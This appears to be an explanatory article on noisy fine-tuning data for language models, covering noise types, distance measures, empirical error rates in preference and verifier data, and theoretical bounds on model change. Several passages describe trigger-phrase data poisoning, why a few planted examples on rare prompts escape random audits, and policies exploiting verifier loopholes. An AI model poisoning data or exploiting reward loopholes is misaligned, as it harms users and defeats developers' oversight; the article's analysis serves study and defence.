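# Noise in fine-tuning data and how far it can change a language model

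## What noisy fine-tuning data is and how output change is measured

Fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on trillions of them. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fine-tuning trains the same network on far fewer examples until it outputs the answer, Paris.

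Some of those examples are wrong. An annotator in a hurry picks the worse of two answers, or a checking program rejects a correct solution over its formatting. Occasionally, someone plants text in a public dataset to change the models that will learn from it. Researchers call all of this noise, and compare the data developers have with the clean data they would have had without it. A fine-tuned model is a policy π, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. The main concern is the output change, which is the distance between the policy learned from clean data and the policy learned from noisy data. Whether a given amount of noise makes that distance large depends on the kind of error and, to a surprising degree, on how the distance is measured.

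### Three forms of fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune in three main ways, often one after another. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents all three as successive stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts. The loss on one prompt x and its example answer y is −log π(y | x), which is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. A wrong label is a wrong answer, such as a worked solution with an arithmetic error. The loss has no term for correctness, so training raises the probability of the error just as it would for a correct step. Many example answers now come from other models. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million traces from two teacher models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A flaw in a teacher model's answers can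 recur across thousands of traces.

Preference training uses comparisons. A person or a judging model looks at two responses to a prompt and marks one of them, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. In the older method a separate reward model learns a score r(x, y) from such pairs, on the assumption that y⁺ wins with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest value of

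E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which preference training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, as Lambert explains, and leaves it less freedom to increase reward.

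Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. It rests on an identity, which *Value Drifts* (2025) gives as r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), so that the policy itself implies a reward. Z(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses to it. The loss on one pair is then

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

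Under either method, a wrong label is a reversed pair, with y⁺ and y⁻ swapped, and training on it favours the worse response. With a reward model, the error acts through the scores, which also cover responses that nobody compared. Two careful people can disagree about which of two poems is better, so an error rate for preferences must be measured against some standard, such as the response most annotators would choose.

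Reinforcement learning with a verifier suits tasks whose answers a program or a model can check, such as mathematics and code. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this setting, a wrong label is an incorrect verdict from the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a false negative in which a rule-based checker rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, and a false positive in which a language model acting as judge accepts a wrong solution because it opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

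A single wrong verdict can affect more than one response. *WildTrace* (2026) outlines group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against the others to the same prompt. If all eight responses in a group are right and the verifier accepts them all, their rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, the rejected response gets a score of about −2.6 and the other seven about +0.4 each, so one error creates a training signal for all eight. There is also no fixed dataset to clean beforehand, because the policy produces its own examples as it learns. Responses that exploit a loophole in the verifier become more common once training rewards them.

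### Kinds of noise

Most terms for label errors come from classification, where each example has one correct label from a short list. They apply well to preference pairs and verdicts, which have two possible labels, but less well to free text, which can be wrong in many different ways.

Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. An annotation tool would produce this noise if it recorded the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, regardless of what the annotator was reading. *Label Noise* (2024) traces this noise model to Angluin and Laird in 1988.

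The flip rate often depends on the correct label. For example, a strict verifier might reject 20% of right answers but accept only 1% of wrong ones. Cai and colleagues model verifiers this way, with a false positive rate ρ₀ and a false negative rate ρ₁, and require ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. A right answer gets a 1 with probability 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong answer with probability ρ₀. If the two rates add up to 1, these probabilities are equal and the verdict carries no information.

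The flip rate can also depend on the individual example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the distribution of the observed label ỹ as P(ỹ | x, y), so two examples of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. The standard case is medical diagnosis from images, where blurred or difficult images are mislabeled more often. Similarly, annotators who compare two answers about drug doses and cannot check the facts may pick the longer one. An average rate can mislead when errors depend on the example, so *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip rates to sum to less than 1 at every x, not merely on average. For example, if a verifier errs on only 5% of all responses, but that 5% consists of every correct answer written as a mixed number, the policy learns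 to avoid mixed numbers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifier errors can depend on content in this way, and they treat their two rates as effective averages.

Replacement goes further than a flip by substituting other material for a share of the examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) deliberately did this to 20%, 30% and 40% of the training data. Itolved swapping answers to questions for random answers from elsewhere in the dataset, and French translations of English sentences for unrelated French sentences. Statisticians describe replacement as a mixture, (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution, ε is the share replaced and Q is the distribution of the replacements. Q can be any distribution, so a guarantee against replacement has to hold for the worst Q.

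In poisoning, an adversary chooses the examples that are added to the data or that replace existing ones. Someone might slip 50 dialogues into a public dataset, each with the same odd phrase in the prompt and a harmful answer after it, hoping that a model trained on them will later give harmful answers when a prompt contains the phrase.

Any of these kinds of noise can be random or consistent. Random errors occur independently across examples, so their effects partly cancel. Consistent errors share a pattern, which the model learns. If 1,000 of 100,000 examples are wrong, the noise rate is 1% whether the errors are unrelated or all recommend the same unsafe dose of the same drug. In the second case, though, the model is trained on 1,000 examples of the same false claim. Poisoning is usually consistent because an attacker wants a particular effect, but a teacher model's recurring mistakes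 or a verifier's failure to catch a certain kind of error can also produce consistent noise unintentionally.

### Distances between datasets

The simplest way to compare a clean dataset with a noisy one is to count the changed examples, k, out of n. The noise rate is ε = k/n. The same count can give different rates in different datasets. Two hundred bad examples make up 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 preference pairs in Olmo 3's reasoning recipe, but less than 0.01% of its 2.3 million supervised traces. An attacker who can plant a fixed number of documents has a fixed k, whereas a careless annotation process produces a roughly fixed ε.

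Total variation distance generalises the noise rate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. A dataset of n examples can be treated as a distribution that draws each example with equal probability. Replacing k of them with examples that were not in the dataset gives a total variation distance of exactly k/n from the original, however much each replacement differs from the example it replaced.

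Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) accounts for the size of each change. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the distance between two texts is the number of characters that must be edited to turn one into the other. Misspelling one letter in every example of a dataset then gives a total variation distance of 1 and a W1 of 1 character. Replacing 1% of the examples with texts that differ from all the originals by 400 characters gives a total variation distance of 0.01 and a W1 of 4 characters. The second dataset is therefore farther from the original by W1 but closer by total variation distance.

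Neither order is the correct one. W1 depends on a distance between examples that someone must choose, so a guarantee in terms of W1 is only as good as that choice. A distance based on characters is a poor choice when meaning matters, because "safe" and "unsafe" differ by only two letters.

### Distances between models

The distance between parameters, ‖θ − θ′‖, is the measure of model change that best suits mathematical proofs, but it is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Here θ and θ′ list all the adjustable numbers in the two networks. Swapping two interchangeable units inside a network, along with their connections, changes θ but leaves every output the same.

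Logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible next token, are closer to behaviour. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves that when the logits change, the probabilities change by at most half as much, measured in Euclidean distance (earlier work had given the factor as 1). But a small change in the probabilities can accompany an arbitrarily large change in the logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, and a token whose probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion has a very different logit but still almost never appears.

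The most direct measure of output change is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over responses to a prompt, either averaged over prompts or taken at the worst prompt. The distance also depends on whether it is measured over single tokens or whole responses, because small differences accumulate. If it is at most 0.001 at each token, it can reach 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39, over responses of 500 tokens.

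Most experiments report a task score, such as the percentage of questions the model gets right, rather than any of these distances. The score can stay the same while the policy changes. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A (right) and B (wrong), and 100 training examples all pair the prompt with A. If the policy can give A any probability and supervised training reaches the minimum of its loss, the policy's probabilities will match the frequencies in the data. Flipping k of the 100 examples to B therefore gives B a probability of k/100.

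| Examples flipped to B | Probability of A | More probable response | Logit of A minus logit of B | Total variation from clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | A | infinite | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | A | 4.60 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.80 | A | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 49 | 0.51 | A | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 51 | 0.49 | B | −0.04 | 0.51 |

A test that takes the more probable response as the model's answer gives a score of 100% from 0 to 49 flips. At 49 flips, a response sampled at random from the policy is wrong almost half the time. Two more flips reduce the score to zero, although they barely change the policy. Scoring random samples would reveal the drift in this example, but not in every case. If a prompt has a polite right answer and a rude right answer, probability can shift from one to the other without affecting accuracy, regardless of the sampling method.

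*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* addresses the same problem inside the network. A model whose score is unchanged may have the same internal representations it would have learned from clean data, or it may have reached that score in another way, and it is impossible to tell which from accuracy alone. The study therefore compares the hidden states and attention patterns of models trained on clean and noisy data, layer by layer.

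### Sensitivity to data and sensitivity to prompts

A Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs a and b, the distance between f(a) and f(b) is at most L times the distance between a and b. If training has such a constant, noise in the data can change the resulting model by at most L times the size of the noise.

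In the two-response prompt, L depends on how output change is measured, even though the data and training stay the same. The total variation distance between policies equals the share of flipped examples, so L = 1. No finite L works for logits, because the first flip reduces the gap between the two logits from infinity to 4.60. Near the halfway point, two flips out of n move the test score from 100% to zero, so L must be at least n/2 for that measure, and no single value works for datasets of every size.

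Much of the literature on Lipschitz constants in neural networks concerns a different question: how far the output of a finished model can change when its prompt changes. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, supply a clear instance. They trained language models on English with its word order shuffled or reversed, and in their supporting material they derive the bound

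‖g_f(x₁) − g_f(x₂)‖ ≤ (L_o + L_g) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Here g_f is the fine-tuned model, x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, L_o is the Lipschitz constant of the pretrained model, and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models. The proof applies the triangle inequality once and assumes that both models are Lipschitz over a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. The restriction to a bounded set matters because standard self-attention, the core operation of these models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, as Luo points out.

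The same g_f appears in both terms on the left. Training on different data produces a different g_f with a different L_g, and the inequality doesn't limit how far apart the old and new models are. For example, if poisoned data teach a model to answer B to every prompt, its constant is 0 because the prompt no longer affects its output, even though the data have completely changed the model. A model with frozen parameters is unaffected by fine-tuning data but may still change its answer because of a misplaced comma in the prompt. A misspelling therefore tests robustness to the prompt when it appears in a user's question, and robustness to data when it appears in a training example. Noise in fine-tuning data concerns only robustness to data, for which the function's input is the whole dataset and the function includes training.

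### Notation

The table below lists symbols that recur in the mathematics of noisy training data, where ℓ(θ; z) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on one training example z.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training examples |
| k | number of changed examples |
| ε | noise rate, k/n |
| π, π_ref | policy, and the reference policy from which preference training starts |
| β | weight of the KL penalty for moving away from π_ref |
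| L | Lipschitz constant |
| γ | strong convexity of the training loss |
| G | largest norm of the gradient of ℓ(θ; z) with respect to θ |
| M | Lipschitz constant of that gradient in the data |

Strong convexity is a lower limit on how sharply a loss curves upward around its minimum. A loss F has strong convexity γ > 0 if F(θ′) ≥ F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² for all θ and θ′. The constant M satisfies ‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ; z′)‖ ≤ M · d(z, z′), where d is the chosen distance between examples.

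G and M bound how much a change in the data can shift the average gradient, which drives training. Replacing k of the n examples shifts that average by at most 2Gk/n = 2Gε, because each replacement removes one gradient of norm at most G and adds another. If W1 is used to measure the distance between the datasets, the shift is at most M times that distance. A larger γ means the loss curves more steeply around its minimum, so the same shift in the gradient moves the minimum less. The loss of a full language model is not strongly convex in its parameters, but some simpler cases do have a positive γ, such as a single linear layer trained with a penalty on large weights while the rest of the network stays frozen.

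## How many errors real fine-tuning data contain

Researchers know the exact noise rate only when they add the errors themselves. For real data, someone has to recheck the labels, and the result depends on who checks and what they count as wrong. Published estimates range from about 1% to over 80%, with both extremes reported for the same dataset.

### Disagreement between annotators

Many preference datasets give one label per pair even when several people judged it, which hides how often those people disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, and the difference between the scores gives the preference.

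Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

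Most of this disagreement is not due to error. For example, one pair in MultiPref answers a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while a factual error or broken output in one of the responses contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. Multiplying these last two figures by each dataset's share of diverging pairs shows that disagreements involving such a mistake affect only 5% to 6% of all pairs in either dataset, although this estimate misses mistakes that every annotator overlooked.

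*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that obscures a true label, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as information. The distinction matters for ε because, if 70% of annotators prefer the short answer, a label from one randomly chosen annotator will go against the majority 30% of the time without anyone making a mistake.

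Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. When the first preference had been slight, they repeated their choice in 17 of 29 cases, not much more often than chance.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. From PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they picked three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

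These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It is hard to say which verdicts were right, since consistent annotators can still be wrong. But the data don't fit a model in which errors are random flips around a shared opinion.

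### Labels that answer a different question

The 1% and 80% estimates are both for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical test for suspicious labels and flagged 1.44% of 118,251 samples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of the responses in 43,452 pairs, and it marked the preferred response as unsafe in 82.2% of them.

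The two results are compatible. Pan and colleagues use the dataset's ratings of harm severity, whereas the preference label marks the safer of two responses, and both may be unsafe. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two guides to hiding a licence plate has labelled the pair correctly, but training on that label as though it marked a safe response would teach the model to treat a harmful response as safe.

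HH-RLHF, another common preference dataset, has the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini judged the rejected response to be safe in 87.2% of 49,388 pairs, because "rejected" there often means less helpful rather than less safe. Of the 92,840 pairs in both datasets, only 11.8% had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. A dataset's noise rate therefore depends on what the dataset is used for. Any mistakes GPT-4o-mini made also affect these rates.

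### Reference answers and verifiers

Mathematics and code datasets also contain errors, although their answers depend less on taste. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers, reports that 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a set of programming problems meant for evaluation. It also reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions, and that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks contain annotation errors. The survey does not give the sample sizes or re-checking rules behind these three figures, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

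Even labels that are meant to be wrong need checking. In one surveyed study, researchers built a set of such labels from a model's supposedly incorrect answers, and 16.4% of the labels turned out to be correct.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest audit of a verifier. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training set of more than 250,000 mathematical problems. A rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, compared the final answers with the answer key. Of the responses it rejected, they kept the 226,000 that had an answer in the required format and gave them to two other language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini. They counted a rejection as wrong only if both models accepted the answer.

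This happened for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The check could not find right answers that only one of the two models had accepted, so the true share may be higher.

The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of all model responses, but it is a share of rejected responses. The false negative rate ρ₁, the share of correct answers that are rejected, is much lower. There were four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total. If the roughly 774,000 responses outside the audit were all correct and accepted, ρ₁ would be 87,000 wrongly rejected answers out of 861,000 correct ones, or about 10%. It would be higher if many of those 774,000 had failed the format check instead.

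Other measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect are in the same range. Rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They rarely accept a wrong answer. Language models used as verifiers both reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

| Verifier | Material | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
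| Language model | MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak language model with a scoring rubric | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model with a scoring rubric | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The standard in the last two rows is a panel of stronger language models, not human experts.

Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its output, more often let wrong answers through. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for patches known to be incorrect that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and for at least 25% in R2E-Gym. SWE-bench Verified is evaluation data, so its figure only suggests what coding rewards may be like. Both figures measure how many tasks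 have a loophole that a determined search can find, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes. They matter for reinforcement learning because the policy also searches for whatever earns a reward.

### Where the errors gather

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, calls consistent variation "systematic." Much of the variation in verifier errors is systematic in this sense.

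The clearest examples of checker error are correct answers rejected for their format. Xu and colleagues traced most wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting or notation, such as when the key gives an interval and the response gives an inequality. In CN_K12, one of their dataset's sources, more than half of the rejections were wrong. An audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of common checkers on the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of reference answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures, so a model that spaces its answers unusually could lose the reward on nearly every problem.

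Errors are also more common on hard problems. One verifier without an answer key rejected 49% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Another study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within groups of eight responses to the same prompt. With that correlation, averaging eight verdicts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may arise because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty.

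The error rate in human labels can depend heavily on who did the labelling. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) compared crowd workers' labels with reference labels in datasets that record who labelled each item. Among 4,048 people who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, agreement with the reference ranged from 9% to 100%. Someone who agrees only 9% of the time on a yes-or-no question is probably applying the instructions backwards, and reversing their labels would raise agreement to 91%. The 82 trained raters of another dataset, GoEmotions, varied much less in quality. Screening annotators in advance may not help, because in *PluriHarms*, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency.

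Language models used as annotators disagree less than people do, but they can share mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), several models compared the same 300 pairs of responses and agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

A verifier's error rate also changes. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the verifier that worked without an answer key went from catching 68% of wrong answers to 17%. Measurements on old responses can therefore miss errors that appear later in training.

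Corrections that use one false positive rate and one false negative rate assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The evidence on formats and difficulty contradicts that assumption, so their guarantees do not apply. Guarantees that hold when an adversary replaces any share ε of the data cover every pattern of error, but they are weak at realistic error rates. With ε = 0.1, the bound 2Gε allows the average gradient to shift by a fifth of G, the largest gradient any single example can have.

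### Estimating the noise rate without clean labels

One method is to label the same examples twice. Suppose each label independently reverses a person's fixed preference with probability ε. Two labels then agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε².

Setting this equal to the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives ε = 20%, and the 17 out of 29 for slight preferences gives about 29%. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 31% from sampling error alone. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change to that answer counts as disagreement here, so the rate of outright reversals may be lower.

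When several annotators label each example, the method of Dawid and Skene (1979) can estimate each person's error rates. It starts from a provisional set of true labels, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each annotator departs from them. It then infers the labels again, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method requires errors to be independent given the true label, so it fails when annotators share mistakes. For example, two language models that agree 90% of the time would each have an error rate of about 5% if their errors were independent. But if both favour long answers, they can agree perfectly and be wrong far more often.

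*REALM* works with a single label per example, as long as the data record who gave it. It assumes that annotator i follows the model's prediction with weight βᵢ and otherwise guesses uniformly among K options:

P(ỹ = y | x, i) = βᵢ · π(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

Training fits βᵢ together with the model. Under this formula, the worst possible annotator guesses at random, so the formula cannot represent the person who is right 9% of the time.

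Confident learning, the test that Pan and colleagues used, works without repeat labels or annotators' names. Researchers train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict labels for the rest, then repeat this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. An example labelled "good" is suspect if the classifier gives "bad" a probability at least as high as it typically gives for examples labelled "bad". Counting the suspect examples in each direction provides estimates of the flip rates. The method assumes that flips depend only on the true class and that the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

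Both assumptions can fail for preferences. Pan and colleagues estimated error rates of 3.58% for HelpSteer and 6.09% for UltraFeedback, but 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, a collection of comparisons between forum posts. It is unlikely that nearly half of SHP's labels are wrong. The high figures probably reflect, at least in part, how hard the labels are to predict from one response. The models score one response at a time, while a label in HH-RLHF or SHP records which of two responses was preferred, and a good response can lose to a better one. Confident learning can also miss consistent errors. If annotators always favour the longer answer, the classifier learns to do the same and is unlikely to flag those labels.

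The most dependable way to estimate the error rate is to re-check a random sample against a trusted standard. Cai and colleagues do this during reinforcement learning by sending a random fraction of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400. If the second model re-checks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 8 were right, then about 20% of the rejections were wrong, or 80 in all. Adding these to the 600 accepted answers gives 680 right answers, so the false negative rate is 80 out of 680, or about 12%. This estimate assumes that all 600 accepted answers are correct and that the second model's judgments are reliable.

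A modest random sample is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, but not to rule out a rare one. If 50 of 500 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the noise rate is 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. Finding no errors in 500 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6%, so a dataset of 200,000 preference pairs could still contain up to about 1,200 bad ones. If 50 of the 200,000 pairs were planted, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 88% of the time.

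## Theorems that bound the change in the model

To relate the noise rate in the data to the change in the model, theorists compare two training runs that differ only in their data and prove a limit on how far apart the resulting models can be. The cleanest results assume an idealized model. Results that are closer to real training depend on constants that are hard to measure, and their limits are often too loose to rule anything out.

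### A model that can fit any distribution

A model with unlimited capacity can learn the responses to each prompt separately. At the minimum of the supervised loss, its policy matches the response frequencies in the data, as in the earlier example with two responses. Let P be the clean distribution, and suppose that replacements from another distribution N make up a share ε of the training data, which therefore follow Q = (1 − ε)P + εN. If P(x) and N(x) are the shares of examples with prompt x, the fraction of training examples for that prompt that come from N is

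w(x) = εN(x) / ((1 − ε)P(x) + εN(x)).

The learned policy mixes the two sources in the same proportion:

π_Q(y | x) = (1 − w(x)) · P(y | x) + w(x) · N(y | x).

The noisy policy differs from the clean policy P(y | x) by w(x) · (N(y | x) − P(y | x)), where N is the distribution of replacement answers. The total variation distance between the two policies is therefore w(x) times the distance between N and P. The distance between N and P is at most 1, and it equals 1 if the replacement answers never occur in the clean data. The policy can therefore move by at most w(x) on prompt x, and this bound holds for whole responses of any length.

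Averaged over the prompts in the training data, w comes to exactly ε, because the denominator of w(x) is the share of prompt x in those data:

Σ Q(x) · w(x) = Σ εN(x) = ε.

The average of w over clean prompts is also at most ε, by Jensen's inequality, because w is a concave function of N(x)/P(x) and that ratio averages at most 1 under P. The average output change is therefore at most ε.

No such constant exists for the worst prompt. Take a dataset of 100,000 examples with ε = 0.001, so 100 of them are replacements. Suppose all 100 have the same prompt, which has a share of only 0.0001 in the clean data, or about 10 examples. Then

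w = 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The policy can change almost completely on this prompt. A test on prompts drawn from the clean data would hardly detect the change, because the average change over those prompts is 0.0001 × 0.91, or about 0.00009. As the prompt becomes rarer, w approaches 1 while ε stays at 0.001.

For any one prompt x in the clean data, w(x) is close to ε · N(x)/P(x) when ε is small enough, where the ratio N(x)/P(x) is a constant specific to that prompt. Random flips affect all prompts in proportion to their frequency, so the ratio is 1 and w(x) = ε for every prompt. The ratio is much larger for errors concentrated on rare prompts, which is one reason to study small amounts of planted data in separate experiments.

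Real networks do not learn each prompt separately. Clean examples can outweigh a few errors on similar prompts, but errors can also spread to similar prompts. The formula is more realistic if x stands for a group of prompts that the model treats alike. A few errors can still change the model's answers to a group that has few clean examples.

### Strongly convex losses

A model with a fixed set of parameters θ can't adjust each prompt independently, so the bound has to go through the parameters. Let F_P(θ) and F_Q(θ) be the average losses on the clean and the changed data, and let θ_P and θ_Q be the parameters that minimize them. Assume that F_P has strong convexity γ. Writing out the definition from θ_P to θ_Q and again from θ_Q to θ_P, then adding the two inequalities, gives

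γ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖² ≤ (∇F_P(θ_Q) − ∇F_P(θ_P)) · (θ_Q − θ_P).

The gradient of a loss is zero at its minimum, so ∇F_P(θ_P) = 0 and ∇F_Q(θ_Q) = 0. One zero can therefore stand in for the other:

γ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖² ≤ (∇F_P(θ_Q) − ∇F_Q(θ_Q)) · (θ_Q − θ_P) ≤ ‖∇F_P(θ_Q) − ∇F_Q(θ_Q)‖ · ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖.

Dividing by γ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖ shows that the minimum moves by at most 1/γ times the gap between the two average gradients. That gap is at most M · W1(P, Q), and at most 2Gε when a share ε of the data is replaced. Hence

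‖θ_Q − θ_P‖ ≤ (M/γ) · W1(P, Q) and ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖ ≤ 2Gε/γ.

A penalty on the weights is the same function in F_P and F_Q, so it cancels from the gap. It can supply the strong convexity without increasing G or M.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the W1 version of this argument for models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper's theorem limits how far retraining moves such a model. In the paper, β is a constant that covers M, and ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, not a noise rate.

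A follow-up by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, restates the theorem in an appendix with the ratio upside down, as γ/β. This is a misprint, since the follow-up's own proofs use β/γ. A loss function from one of those proofs makes the right order easy to check. In the present notation it is

ℓ(θ; z) = (γ/2)θ² − Mzθ,

where θ and z are single numbers. Its minimum is at θ = Mz/γ, so moving all the data from z to z′ moves the minimum by exactly (M/γ) · |z − z′|. The bound therefore holds with equality here, and nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

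The order of the ratio makes a large difference. For a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults from ten features, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report β = 4.72 and γ = 0.054, so the correct ratio, β/γ, is about 87 and the inverted one is 0.011. With the correct ratio, shifting 1% of the examples by one unit, a W1 distance of 0.01, could move the parameters by as much as 0.87.

Without strong convexity, an arbitrarily small change in the data can have a large effect. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a loss proportional to zθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1. The minimum is at θ = −1 if z averages 0.001 and at θ = 1 if z averages −0.001. The parameter crosses its entire range because the loss has no curvature.

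### From parameters to whole responses

Parameter distance matters only through its effect on the policy. Take G = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The second bound then allows the parameters to move by

2 × 1 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1.

If no logit changes by more than δ, the odds of any set of tokens change by a factor of at most e^(2δ), and the set's total probability changes by at most tanh(δ/2). Suppose that each logit changes by at most 0.2 for every unit of movement in the parameters. After one unit of movement, δ is at most 0.2, so the total probability changes by at most tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, as in a rise from 45% to 55%.

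That guarantee is useful for one token. To extend it to a whole response, we can replace the old policy with the new one at one token position at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution over responses by at most the single-token limit, so the total change is at most the sum of these limits. The sum is just under 1 for ten tokens and 1.10 for eleven. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about responses longer than ten tokens.

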